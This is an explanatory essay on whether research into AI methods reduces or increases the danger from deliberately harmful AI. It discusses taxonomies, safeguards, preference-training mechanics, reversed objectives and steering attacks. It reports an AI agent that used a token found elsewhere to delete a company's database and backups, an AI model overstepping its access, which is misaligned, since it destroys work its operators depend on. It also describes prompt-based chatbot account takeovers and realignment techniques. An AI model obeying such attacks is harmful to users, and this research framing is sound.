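# Does research on better AI methods reduce or increase the danger from intentionally harmful AI?

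## What intentionally harmful AI is and how research could affect it

Intentionally harmful AI is artificial intelligence that someone builds, adapts or directs to cause harm. Examples include a chatbot that a fraudster uses to win the trust of lonely people and an image generator that someone has retrained to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Weapons and state surveillance are disputed cases, since the people who build them usually regard them as legitimate. The term does not cover harm that AI causes by accident or through goals that nobody meant it to have.

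Research on AI methods could increase this danger in some ways and reduce it in others, so its overall effect depends on how these add up. A cheaper training method puts capable systems within reach of more people, including some criminals. A better method for finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and its effect may depend heavily on who uses it first. A better method for making models refuse dangerous requests keeps at least some attackers from getting help from those models.

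### Accident, misuse and purpose-built harm

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent (a program in which an AI model takes actions on a computer as well as writing text) deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, customers lost reservations and some could not find records for people who were arriving to pick up their cars. The company's founder said, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, that the agent had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to issue the deletion command. Because nobody involved wanted this, it belongs with accidents and with misalignment, which is a system's pursuit of goals that its designers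 or operators did not intend.

Misuse, by contrast, is when someone deliberately does harm with a system made for general or legitimate purposes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes how, that same April, attackers needed only simple text prompts to get Meta's customer-support chatbot to link existing Instagram accounts to new email addresses they controlled. The attackers took over the accounts of ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House, and put some of them up for sale.

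The remaining case is purpose-built harmful AI, meaning a system that its builder designed or retrained for a harmful end. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) compare such a system to a weapon and a general-purpose one to a hammer, which people can also use to hurt someone, on purpose or through carelessness. Their example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers altered to spread falsehoods as a demonstration. Underground markets also sell ready-made AI tools for attacks, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Such a tool is purpose-built if the seller retrained a model for crime, but putting a new interface on an ordinary chatbot is closer to misuse.

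These cases differ in whether somebody intended the harm, and the system's behaviour alone may not reveal that. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to reduce the number of customers who cancel. It finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. If a stalker had directed an agent to send the same messages, the recipient would see no difference, but the case would be misuse.

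Recklessness falls between accidental and intentional harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers knowingly accepted a risk but did not want anyone to die, so the case is not intentional harm as defined here. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude more broadly that people who discuss accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm and miss the earlier pressures and incentives. This applies to research because it nearly always has its effect early, by changing what is available, and to whom, long before anyone decides to attack.

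Definitions of AI risk that look complete can also leave out malicious developers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Harm that the developer intends fits neither definition. This isn't really an oversight, since they are describing what a well-meaning laboratory can do about its own models and say that their categories are not exhaustive. But a plan that covers both misuse and misalignment, as they define them, may still not address AI that is built to cause harm.

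Deliberate harm accounts for a large share of recorded AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026. They classified 43% under malicious actors and misuse, and 13% under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. These figures don't measure severity, and the databases rely on media coverage, which misses many incidents. The 43% also leaves out at least some clearly deliberate harm, such as the Instagram takeovers, which were classified as a security vulnerability.

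### Yampolskiy's table

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AI by when it became dangerous and why. "Deployment" means putting a system into use. Each cell below gives one or two of his examples, shortened.

| When it became dangerous | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) Malicious software and weapons; sabotage of code or training data | (c) Bugs, or goals that the designers specified badly | (e) A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (g) A self-improving system that develops goals of its own |
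| After deployment | (b) Harmful orders from a user; hackers who alter the system | (d) Misread commands; flaws that nobody had detected | (f) A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware | (h) A very advanced system that removes its own safety mechanisms |

Intentionally harmful AI falls in the "on purpose" column, cells a and b, which Yampolskiy thought held the worst dangers. Systems built to do harm mostly belong in cell a, and misuse mostly belongs in cell b. In one of his examples of misuse, a hacker flips a single plus or minus sign in the formula that scores a medical system's success, so the system tries to maximise the number of cancer cases. As another example, he expected off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" architecture, which would make it easy for a user to order something harmful. That description fits the general-purpose models that a billion people now use fairly well.

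The table's two rows, before and after deployment, fit current practice less well than its columns. Suppose a company releases a harmless model and a criminal downloads it and retrains it to write malicious software. The danger arose after the company deployed its model, which points to cell b, but before the criminal deployed his, since the retrained version is a new system he has yet to use. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), who built their classification in *The AI Risk Repository* on Yampolskiy's, concede that a simple before-and-after split does not match how developers now work, because models go through repeated rounds of release, monitoring and retraining. It seems best to rely on the column and treat the row as a rough guide.

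Slattery and colleagues gathered 1,725 descriptions of AI risk from 74 earlier frameworks. They found that 35% described intentional harm and 35% unintentional harm, with the intent unclear in the rest. Their scheme counts harm as intentional whether a person or an AI system pursues the harmful goal. These figures don't show how often such harm happens, but they suggest that people who write about AI risk give intentional and unintentional harm about equal space.

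### How developers make a language model, and what researchers try to improve

Many of the systems at issue are language models, which produce text and computer code, or agents built around them. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple, connected processing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection, and almost everything the model can do depends on them.

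Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the network is given a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant, because it continues text and may not answer a question.

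The second stage, post-training, turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds of output more likely and the disliked kinds less likely. Often a second model learns to predict these judgements, so that it can score far more outputs than people could read. For mathematics and programming, developers can score outputs by automatically checking whether the answer is right. Pre-training needs much more computing power than post-training, and someone who starts from another developer's finished model can skip it.

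Alignment is the effort to get a system to pursue the goals that some person or group intends. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly narrower definition, in which a system is aligned when it is trying to behave as some human intends, even if it lacks the ability to succeed. Anwar and colleagues take that human to be the developer. Neither definition requires the intentions to be good, and Anwar and colleagues say that alignment could make a system more dangerous if its developer wanted that. The person or group whose goals the system follows is its alignment target, which could be a hospital or a fraudster.

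Capability research makes AI able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Examples include larger training runs and methods that let a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which have produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Another example is distillation, in which a developer cheaply copies some of a stronger model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Capability and alignment research overlap in practice. Training on human feedback is an alignment method, but it also made models far more useful and therefore more commercially valuable.

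Safeguards are measures meant to stop a system from helping with harm. Some are built into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model. Shah and colleagues list monitoring for signs of abuse, restricting the riskiest abilities to vetted users, and securing the weights against theft. Many products also use filters to block dangerous requests or answers.

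Most safeguards on a model depend on the developer keeping control of it. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers and have no access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Such models are valuable to researchers and smaller companies, but the developer cannot recall them after release, users can run them where nobody is monitoring, and their built-in refusals are easier to remove.

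### A way to keep count

Arguments about research and harmful AI often go wrong because one side is talking about how many people can attack and the other about how often attacks work. A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep these apart. It is a device made for the present discussion and comes from no published model:

*expected successful attacks = people willing × share able to obtain a suitable system × chance that an attempt beats the defences*

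The expected damage is the result multiplied by the average damage per success. This assumes, for simplicity, that everyone who is both willing and able makes one attempt.

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to carry out an attack, 10% of them can obtain a suitable AI system, and 2% of attempts succeed. Then 100 people try and 2 succeed. Now suppose research makes good models cheap, which triples the share who can obtain one to 30%, and also helps defenders halve the success rate to 1%. Then 300 people try and 3 succeed, which is 50% more successes than before despite the better defenses. To keep the number of successes at 2, defenders would have to cut the success rate to about 0.67%, a third of its original level. At a 1% success rate, total damage would stay the same if each success did a third less harm.

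Research can change each of these factors, often in opposite directions. Cheaper training and open release raise the share of people who are able to carry out an attack, while safeguards lower it. Better tools for finding software flaws raise the success rate when attackers use them and lower it when defenders do. Research could also change the number of willing people, since an attack that looks easy and reliable may tempt people whom a difficult one would not. Whether better methods help criminals more than their victims therefore depends on the sizes of these effects.

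The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. A falling success rate can also mean either that defences are working or only that less skilled attackers have joined. Suppose that access triples as before but the defences don't improve. The original 100 attackers still succeed 2% of the time, for 2 successes. The 200 newcomers are less skilled and succeed only 0.5% of the time, for 1 more. The total is 3 and the average success rate is 1%, the same as in the first example. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who the attackers are.

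Some of the 3 successes might have happened without AI. What matters for judging research is marginal risk, the danger that a new system adds to what was already possible. It also makes sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm. Many people are willing to commit fraud, and each success does fairly modest damage, so changes in access and success rates should show up in the totals. Probably very few people are willing to use a weapon that could kill thousands, but each success would do enormous damage. The expected number of attacks could then stay well below one even if most of the expected damage came from the small chance of an attack. Years without an attack would be little evidence of whether research had raised or lowered that chance.

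## The argument that safety research does not reach AI built to do harm

Yampolskiy concluded from his table that most work on AI safety in 2015 dealt with systems made dangerous by bad design, whereas he thought the most important problem was systems that someone makes dangerous on purpose. He also thought sceptics would find deliberate harm harder to dismiss. They could answer warnings about accidents by saying that the faults depend on how engineers build a system and may never appear in a real one, but that reply fails if the builder intends the system to be dangerous.

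A year later he and Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, took the case further. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, discuss who might want to build a malevolent AI and why safety researchers should study the possibility. Neither paper sets the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Most safety research tries to prevent unintended harm.
2. A builder who wants to do harm will not adopt its results, or will turn them to his own end.
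3. A system made harmful on purpose can contain every other kind of fault as well, so it is the worst case.
4. So progress on alignment leaves the worst case untouched.

The conclusion also requires the assumption that safety research can make a system less harmful only if whoever built the system chooses to use that research. Neither paper states this assumption, but most of the replies depend on whether it is true.

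### What safety researchers work on

Some researchers limit AI safety to accidents by definition. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A scam chatbot that works as its owner wishes meets both definitions, because the owner intends the harm and nobody is attacking the chatbot.

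They illustrate the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To catch random errors, Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message and that Bob calculates again when it arrives. This doesn't stop an eavesdropper, Eve, who can change the message and work out a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The example extends to purpose-built harmful AI. If Alice is a blackmailer, the checksum and the keyed code still work, and Bob receives the threat exactly as she wrote it.

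Lin and colleagues themselves note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* does count malicious use as a safety problem. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of the field's technical work, defines its subject as preventing "large unintended negative effects" and deliberately leaves out misuse. It still has headings for safeguards that block harmful requests, tests of whether models have knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons, and methods that make open-weight models harder to retrain for harm. Those headings list 17 pieces of work, while the whole survey has about 800 links. The survey would presumably list more such work if it had not set misuse aside, so the count is better evidence of how the field describes itself than of where people spend their time.

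Catalogues of risk look different from catalogues of research. Slattery and colleagues, who found intentional and unintentional harm equally common, also classified the risks by who causes them and when. The most common category was harm that a human causes intentionally after a system is deployed, at 18% of the risks, followed by harm that an AI system causes unintentionally after deployment, at 14%. Only 2% of the risks involved harm that a human causes intentionally before deployment, the category where an AI built for a harmful purpose would most naturally fit.

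These counts measure how many categories people wrote down, not research effort, and a risk assessor who describes a purpose-built weapon by its use may well place the harm after deployment. Still, the counts suggest that people who think about AI risk mostly picture malice as the abuse of a finished system, and give much less attention to people who build harmful ones.

Premise 1 therefore seems right about technical research called AI safety, but less so about the wider field. It also describes a chosen emphasis, which researchers could change. For example, Google DeepMind's plan already covers misuse by users.

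### What a harmful builder would do with the results

Pistono and Yampolskiy suggest that safety research could backfire. The literature on AI risk recommends precautions for any advanced project, and someone who did the opposite would often end up with a dangerous system.

This is true, but doing the opposite of what safety advice recommends would mostly cause accidents rather than harm to a chosen target. The resulting system may fail or turn on its owner. A thief who wants to empty particular bank accounts needs software that does what he tells it, and carelessness won't give him that. Pistono and Yampolskiy themselves say that an ill-informed designer with no bad intentions could make the general mistakes they describe.

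How a malicious developer uses safety research probably depends on what the research is for. He has no reason to train his model to refuse criminal requests, since he will be the one making them. But he does want a system that reliably pursues the goals he gives it, so alignment methods may help him.

Yampolskiy counted robot soldiers, drones and cyberweapons as the main kinds of purposefully dangerous AI. But an army does not want its drones to fire on its own troops, and it would presumably welcome research that made such mistakes rarer. In that case, safety research does reach a system built to kill, and it prevents some accidental deaths without preventing the killings the army intends.

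So it is wrong to say that a harmful builder will ignore safety research. Premise 2 is true only in the narrower sense that the research does not make him want a less harmful goal.

### A satire about passing the tests

Critics in AI ethics have made a parallel argument about standards for fair and open algorithms. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that grinds up old people and sells them as food. Its algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, checks from photographs whether they look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The researchers in the story improve the system until it satisfies a well-known ethical framework for fair, accountable and transparent algorithms.

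The first concern is fairness. An audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender to be killed, but only 33.3% of white women who are not transgender and 1% to 3% of white transgender and non-binary people. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the rates for all groups now fall between 41% and 57%. According to the paper's tables, the rate for these white men stays at 44.6% while the rate for every other group rises, so the algorithm becomes fairer by selecting many more people.

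For accountability, the drone gives each victim ten seconds to say whether the choice was a mistake, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. If they win, the company will supply another old person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables that went into the decision, including the number of Christmas cards the victim received. In their discussion, Keyes and colleagues partly drop the satire and criticize this kind of ethics for treating a moral failure as a fault in the data or the deployment and leaving out the question of whether murdering the elderly is obscene in principle.

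The satire works better against fairness than against accountability. Equal selection rates are a real standard of fairness, and the killing machine meets it. But ten seconds with a drone is accountability in name only, and a system properly answerable to the people it affected would be shut down after their first complaint. A defender of the framework could fairly say that the story shows how companies water down a good principle. Even then, the victims' protection would come from their power to refuse, which a technical audit cannot give them.

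In *Slurry-as-a-Service*, a satirical sequel, Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) target attempts to align language models with the values of different communities. Their imaginary product is tested in 32 communities, and success means killing women, immigrants or dissidents at close to the rate each community prefers. The example illustrates that a system can match its alignment target very well even when the target is monstrous. In a note on the satire, they say they do not think all alignment is evil, but that treating the choice of values as a technical problem may not be enough if it allows systems to do harm.

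### Whether deliberate harm is the worst case

Yampolskiy ranks deliberate design first because it "can include all other types of unsafe modules". A malicious builder could deliberately reproduce any accidental fault and add features that no accident would produce. The worst deliberate system is therefore at least as bad as the worst accidental one, provided that the builder knows how to produce the faults and wants them.

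Most builders of harmful AI would not want it to have faults. Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to create a malevolent AI, from armies and corporations to psychopaths, and most of these want power, money or some other advantage. A government that seeks to dominate its rivals, for example, has no use for an AI that develops goals of its own. Doomsday cults are the clearest exception, since they might welcome any fault that made the damage greater.

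The ranking also matters less for the most severe harms. Pistono and Yampolskiy call the extermination of humanity arguably the worst outcome, because nobody could undo it. But Yampolskiy's examples of mistakes include an AI that kills people to protect itself. If an accident could also cause extinction, a malicious builder cannot do much worse, except perhaps through deliberate torture, which Pistono and Yampolskiy also discuss.

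His claim that deliberate harm is the hardest kind to defend against seems stronger. Unlike a bug, a person can respond to a defence by trying something else.

Deliberate harm is the worst case, but it may be too unlikely to deserve the most attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident has a 5% chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, while a deliberate attack has a 0.1% chance and would do 1,000. The expected damage is 5 units from the accident and 1 from the attack. Research that halved the chance of the accident would prevent 2.5 units of expected damage, more than research that ruled out the attack. If the attack's chance were 1%, its expected damage would be 10 units, and ruling it out would prevent more damage than halving the chance of the accident.

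In *Fighting malevolent AI* (2016), a popular version of the argument published in The Conversation, Yampolskiy says that deliberate actions and engineering mistakes are both much more likely sources of dangerous AI than machines that become self-aware and rebel. He doesn't estimate how likely deliberate harm is compared with mistakes. Without that estimate, Premise 3 holds only as a claim about how bad things could get, which isn't enough to set priorities.

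### People who borrow their models

The unstated assumption was that research helps only if the builder of a dangerous system adopts it. That might be true if everyone who wanted a harmful AI built it from scratch, but developing a leading model that way costs too much for nearly everyone on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list except governments, armies and large companies. The rest have to start from a cheaper model or something somebody else made. The Instagram attackers, for example, used Meta's own chatbot.

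Someone who uses a model built by another developer gets it with that developer's safeguards. If they use it on a company's computers, those safeguards apply whether or not they approve of safety research. Safety research already includes work on such safeguards. The entry on safeguards in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* database lists monitoring for misuse among the aims, along with preventing harm even when the underlying model has weaknesses.

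Yampolskiy would presumably accept this, since *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malevolent people does not count as a working safety mechanism. That is a reason to build better safeguards, and it assumes that safeguards can in principle work against people who mean harm.

Safeguards in a borrowed model are less effective when the borrower can change the model. Pistono and Yampolskiy distrusted secret, proprietary software because it lets a malevolent project escape scrutiny, but they also warned that widely shared code could let people with little technical skill convert a safe AI into a malevolent one. They said it was unclear how to prevent this. Researchers are now working on open-weight models that resist retraining for harmful purposes, for instance by filtering dangerous material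 out of the training data so that a criminal has less of it to recover.

Safety research on borrowed models reduces the share of people willing to do harm who can obtain a suitable system, even though it does not change anyone's intentions. The size of the reduction depends on how well the safeguards hold, but any reduction refutes the claim that alignment and safety work have no effect on deliberate harm.

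Safety research does not reach people who can train a capable model themselves or who strip the safeguards from someone else's. Pistono and Yampolskiy suggest that safety researchers who understood AI well enough might be able to repair even a malevolent system and make it friendly, but they add that its builder would no doubt equip it to resist.

### A protective first superintelligence

A more ambitious reply is that alignment research could protect people even from builders who do not use it and whom safeguards cannot reach. Suppose well-meaning developers create the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and alignment research has succeeded in making it benevolent. It might then be able to detect and stop every later attempt to build a malevolent one. Yampolskiy attributes the idea to others, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the "singleton", a single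 agency with the final say over the world, and Ben Goertzel's proposal for a global "AI Nanny".

Yampolskiy thinks it might work but is very likely to fail. A malevolent system might come first, or the singleton might not be powerful enough to stop all the others. He also warns that a war between AI systems could be extremely dangerous for humanity, regardless of which side deserved to win.

Elsewhere, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker hold that every security system eventually fails, but a guardian of this kind would have to succeed every time. If it stopped 99.9% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 got through would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a powerful guardian might also defeat a malevolent system after its creation, and might learn from each attempt. Still, it shows how reliable the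 guardian would have to be.

A guardian strong enough to do the job would also be dangerous itself. Yampolskiy's examples of mistakes include an AI that protects humanity like an overly strict parent and leaves people no free will. People also disagree about what is benevolent. Yampolskiy imagines the Islamic State correctly designing an AI to enforce its version of religious law, and Western countries correctly designing one to enforce liberal democracy. He points out that each side might regard the other's system as malevolent.

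The hope for a protective superintelligence is therefore a weak reason for confidence, but it does show that alignment research could in principle affect even builders who train their own systems. The original conclusion is still right that alignment research does nothing directly to restrain a well-resourced builder who wants to do harm. This gap is serious because such builders include states, but it does not mean that safety research has no bearing on intentionally harmful AI.

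### Studying harmful AI in order to stop it

Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted researchers to study malevolent AI directly, as computer security experts study attacks, and did not conclude that safety research was futile. People in computer security publish both exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws) and defences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy credit this exchange with keeping the two in balance. By 2016 there were hundreds of papers on how to build a safe machine and, as far as they knew, none on how someone might build a malevolent one. The Conversation's article compares the work to medical research on how diseases arise and spread, and adds that knowing who might attack, and how, gives researchers time to prepare.

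An obvious objection to such studies is that they could teach people how to do harm. To reduce this risk, Pistono and Yampolskiy withheld details that would help malicious people, were not obvious, and could not be fixed quickly. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before releasing any problematic code.

Their comparison with software may also be too optimistic. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why disclosing a flaw often helps defenders in computer security. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret helps less than it might seem to.

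Attacks that use AI often exploit something that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which society can't easily give up. In extreme cases, knowledge may be almost useless to a defender. For example, knowing how to design a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help people build better bunkers.

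They also argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use an idea but could not have come up with it. Very capable attackers would discover the method anyway, and those with no skill could not apply it. Large technology companies, which often have to provide the defence, may be able to work out the same idea themselves and so gain less from publication.

Grover, a model that generates fake news, shows how research can help both defenders and attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built it to learn how to detect such articles, and it could help recognise its own. But when the team used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. An attacker with access to the detector could have done the same filtering.

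Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, although they leave out the wider benefits of open science. Their objection is to publication, and researchers can study a danger without publishing their findings. Still, the precautions in *Unethical Research* should restrict publication more than the comparison with software suggests. If many of the weaknesses that AI exploits cannot be fixed quickly, a researcher who followed those precautions would have to withhold much that a software security expert would publish.

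## Why the same methods serve good and harmful goals

Pistono and Yampolskiy's precautions were meant for research on malevolent AI, but ordinary alignment research can also help someone who wants to build a harmful AI. Most alignment methods use rules or examples to specify the behaviour somebody wants, then adjust the model until it behaves that way, and the procedure is the same whether that behaviour is good or harmful.

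### How a model learns from preferences

Many developers tune their models by having people compare answers. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which an annotator picks the better of two answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer bluntly tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warmer, starting with sympathy and then suggesting a quick practice run and a rest.

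Developers originally used such choices to train the second model that scores answers, known as the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a simpler way that trains the language model on the choices directly. For each pair of answers it calculates a number called the loss, which is high when the model leans towards the answer that the annotator rejected. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. The loss for one pair is

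*loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) ] )*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the prompt, *a* is the answer that the annotator preferred, and *b* is the one that the annotator rejected.
- π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to prompt *x*, and π(b|x) is the same for answer *b*.
- π₀ is the corresponding probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
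- log is the natural logarithm.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference model.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The first minus the second is the margin in favour of the preferred answer. The formula uses a standard model of choice, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that β times the log-ratio can stand in for the score. The sigmoid therefore gives the probability of the annotator's actual choice under this model of choice.

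Suppose β is 1 and an annotator prefers a polite answer to a curt one. After some training, the polite answer is 1.35 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so its log-ratio is 0.3. The curt answer is 0.82 times as likely as before, so its log-ratio is −0.2. The margin is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or 0.47. Further training would widen the margin and reduce the loss.

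If someone swaps the labels so that the curt answer counts as the preferred one, the model is unchanged, but the margin is now −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. To lower the loss, training has to make the curt answer more likely relative to the polite one. Once the margin reaches 0.5 in favour of the curt answer, the loss is 0.47 again, and by this measure the training has gone just as well.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose. Swapping the labels at this point reverses the direction in which the loss pushes every weight but doesn't change the size of the push. The calculation takes four lines of code in Lambert's textbook, and the annotator's judgement affects it only by determining which answer is marked "chosen".

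Annotators sometimes flip a label by accident. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss to allow for the chance that any given label is wrong. This kind of correction would probably not detect the deliberate reversal of every label, because a consistent preference for rudeness looks as orderly in the data as one for politeness. It might even help someone building a harmful AI if their annotators were careless or secretly chose the harmless answers.

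Lambert considers the choice among algorithms like this one far less important than the starting model and the data. If he is right, publishing a new loss function does little to help someone build an intentionally harmful AI. A capable starting model and good examples of the desired behaviour would help them more.

### Two reversed objectives

Researchers at OpenAI once reversed a model's objective by mistake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive tone (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They trained a reward model on annotators' choices of the best of four continuations. With only 5,000 of these comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

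The language model's reward was its score from the reward model minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model's language. Without the penalty, a model trained only to raise its score tends to drift into incoherent text. During one training run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get low scores. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Presumably the penalty was already part of the reward, so it was flipped twice and still kept the model close to the original language. As a result, the model learned to produce the worst-rated text it could while still writing natural English.

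Annotators had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model soon produced only such continuations, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any annotator stop a run that was going wrong, as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

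The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals later reversed an objective on purpose, as a test, after it was invited to speak at an arms control conference in Switzerland about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its software normally penalised toxicity when it searched for new compounds, and the company changed it to reward toxicity. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, including a nerve agent. The company's researchers, who had spent decades using computers to improve health, said the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them before.

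The company made none of these molecules, and an attacker would still have to produce one, keep it stable and deliver it. Anyone able to do that could use a known poison instead. The researchers reply that many firms make chemicals to order and that few checks would stop them from making new toxic ones. Their experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that designing new poisons took very little work for people who already had the software.

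In both cases, the harmful result depended on careful work to identify what to avoid. OpenAI's annotators had clear instructions about unacceptable text, and the drug company had software that could recognise toxicity. Both systems would have found the worst results less reliably if their developers had been less able to measure them.

### Constitutional AI and the alignment paradox

Some developers have acknowledged that their alignment methods could serve harmful goals. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method for making models less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The developers write a set of principles. A model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and later to judge which of two answers is less harmful. Those judgements replace the human annotator's choices.

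In tests by Bai and colleagues, annotators rated models trained with this method as less harmful than models trained on human feedback. But Bai and colleagues also say the method has a dual use. They argue that each advance, from writing prompts to human feedback to written principles, has made it easier to train a model that behaves as its creators intend, and so "easier to train pernicious systems". They think the part of the method that trains a model on its own revised answers may be especially easy to use, since it avoids the technical difficulties of reinforcement learning.

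Replacing human annotators may also remove a check on people who build harmful AI. Someone who wanted to train a model for blackmail with human feedback would have to pay people to compare thousands of threats, and any one of them could go to the police. A model that applies written principles won't report the builder unless somebody has built it to. Bai and colleagues raise a related worry that developers could deploy systems that people have barely observed or tested. They also point out that fewer people would have to do the unpleasant work of provoking models into writing harmful text.

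*The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) argues that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier it may become for someone else to realign it with opposing ones. A model that avoids bad behaviour has to distinguish it from good behaviour. If training separates the two cleanly inside the model, an attacker may be able to replace one with the other without changing anything else.

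West and Aydin's simplest example uses the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt. The states that lead to pro-Putin answers differ from those that lead to neutral answers by roughly the same amounts, whatever the prompt. This set of differences is called a steering vector. An attacker with access to the model's internals can add it to the state to get a pro-Putin answer, or subtract it to get an anti-Putin one. Researchers have used steering to change a wide range of behaviours. West and Aydin also claim that steering works better on better-aligned models, but they offer only a diagram and no measurements. They do cite theoretical and experimental support for a similar claim about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

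Another of their attacks requires no access to the model's internals. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence about Russia's attack on Ukraine so that it justified the attack, but it readily turned a sentence that justified the attack into a neutral one. An attacker could collect many such pairs and use them to train a second model to do the reverse. West and Aydin imagine an autocratic state that cannot afford to build its own chatbot. It could set up a website that forwards questions to a foreign one and edits the answers before users see them.

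This attack works for propaganda, where the chatbot gives an answer and the attacker only has to slant it. It would not get weapon instructions from a chatbot that refuses to provide any, because there would be nothing to edit. A less aligned model might write the propaganda on request, in which case the attacker would not need a second model. West and Aydin show that alignment can give an attacker useful material, but not that it makes harmful output easier to get overall.

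### How alignment methods have served censorship

Governments already use these methods to control what people can learn from chatbots. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, examine what a censor would need at each of three stages where developers shape a model's behaviour. Developers can filter the text that a model learns from, train the model further on preferences or written guidelines, or control it while it runs. Controls on a running model include a system prompt (a hidden set of instructions that precedes each conversation) and filters that check requests and answers. The table summarises Ball and Hackemann's assessment.

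| | Filtering training data | Preference and guideline training | Controls while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
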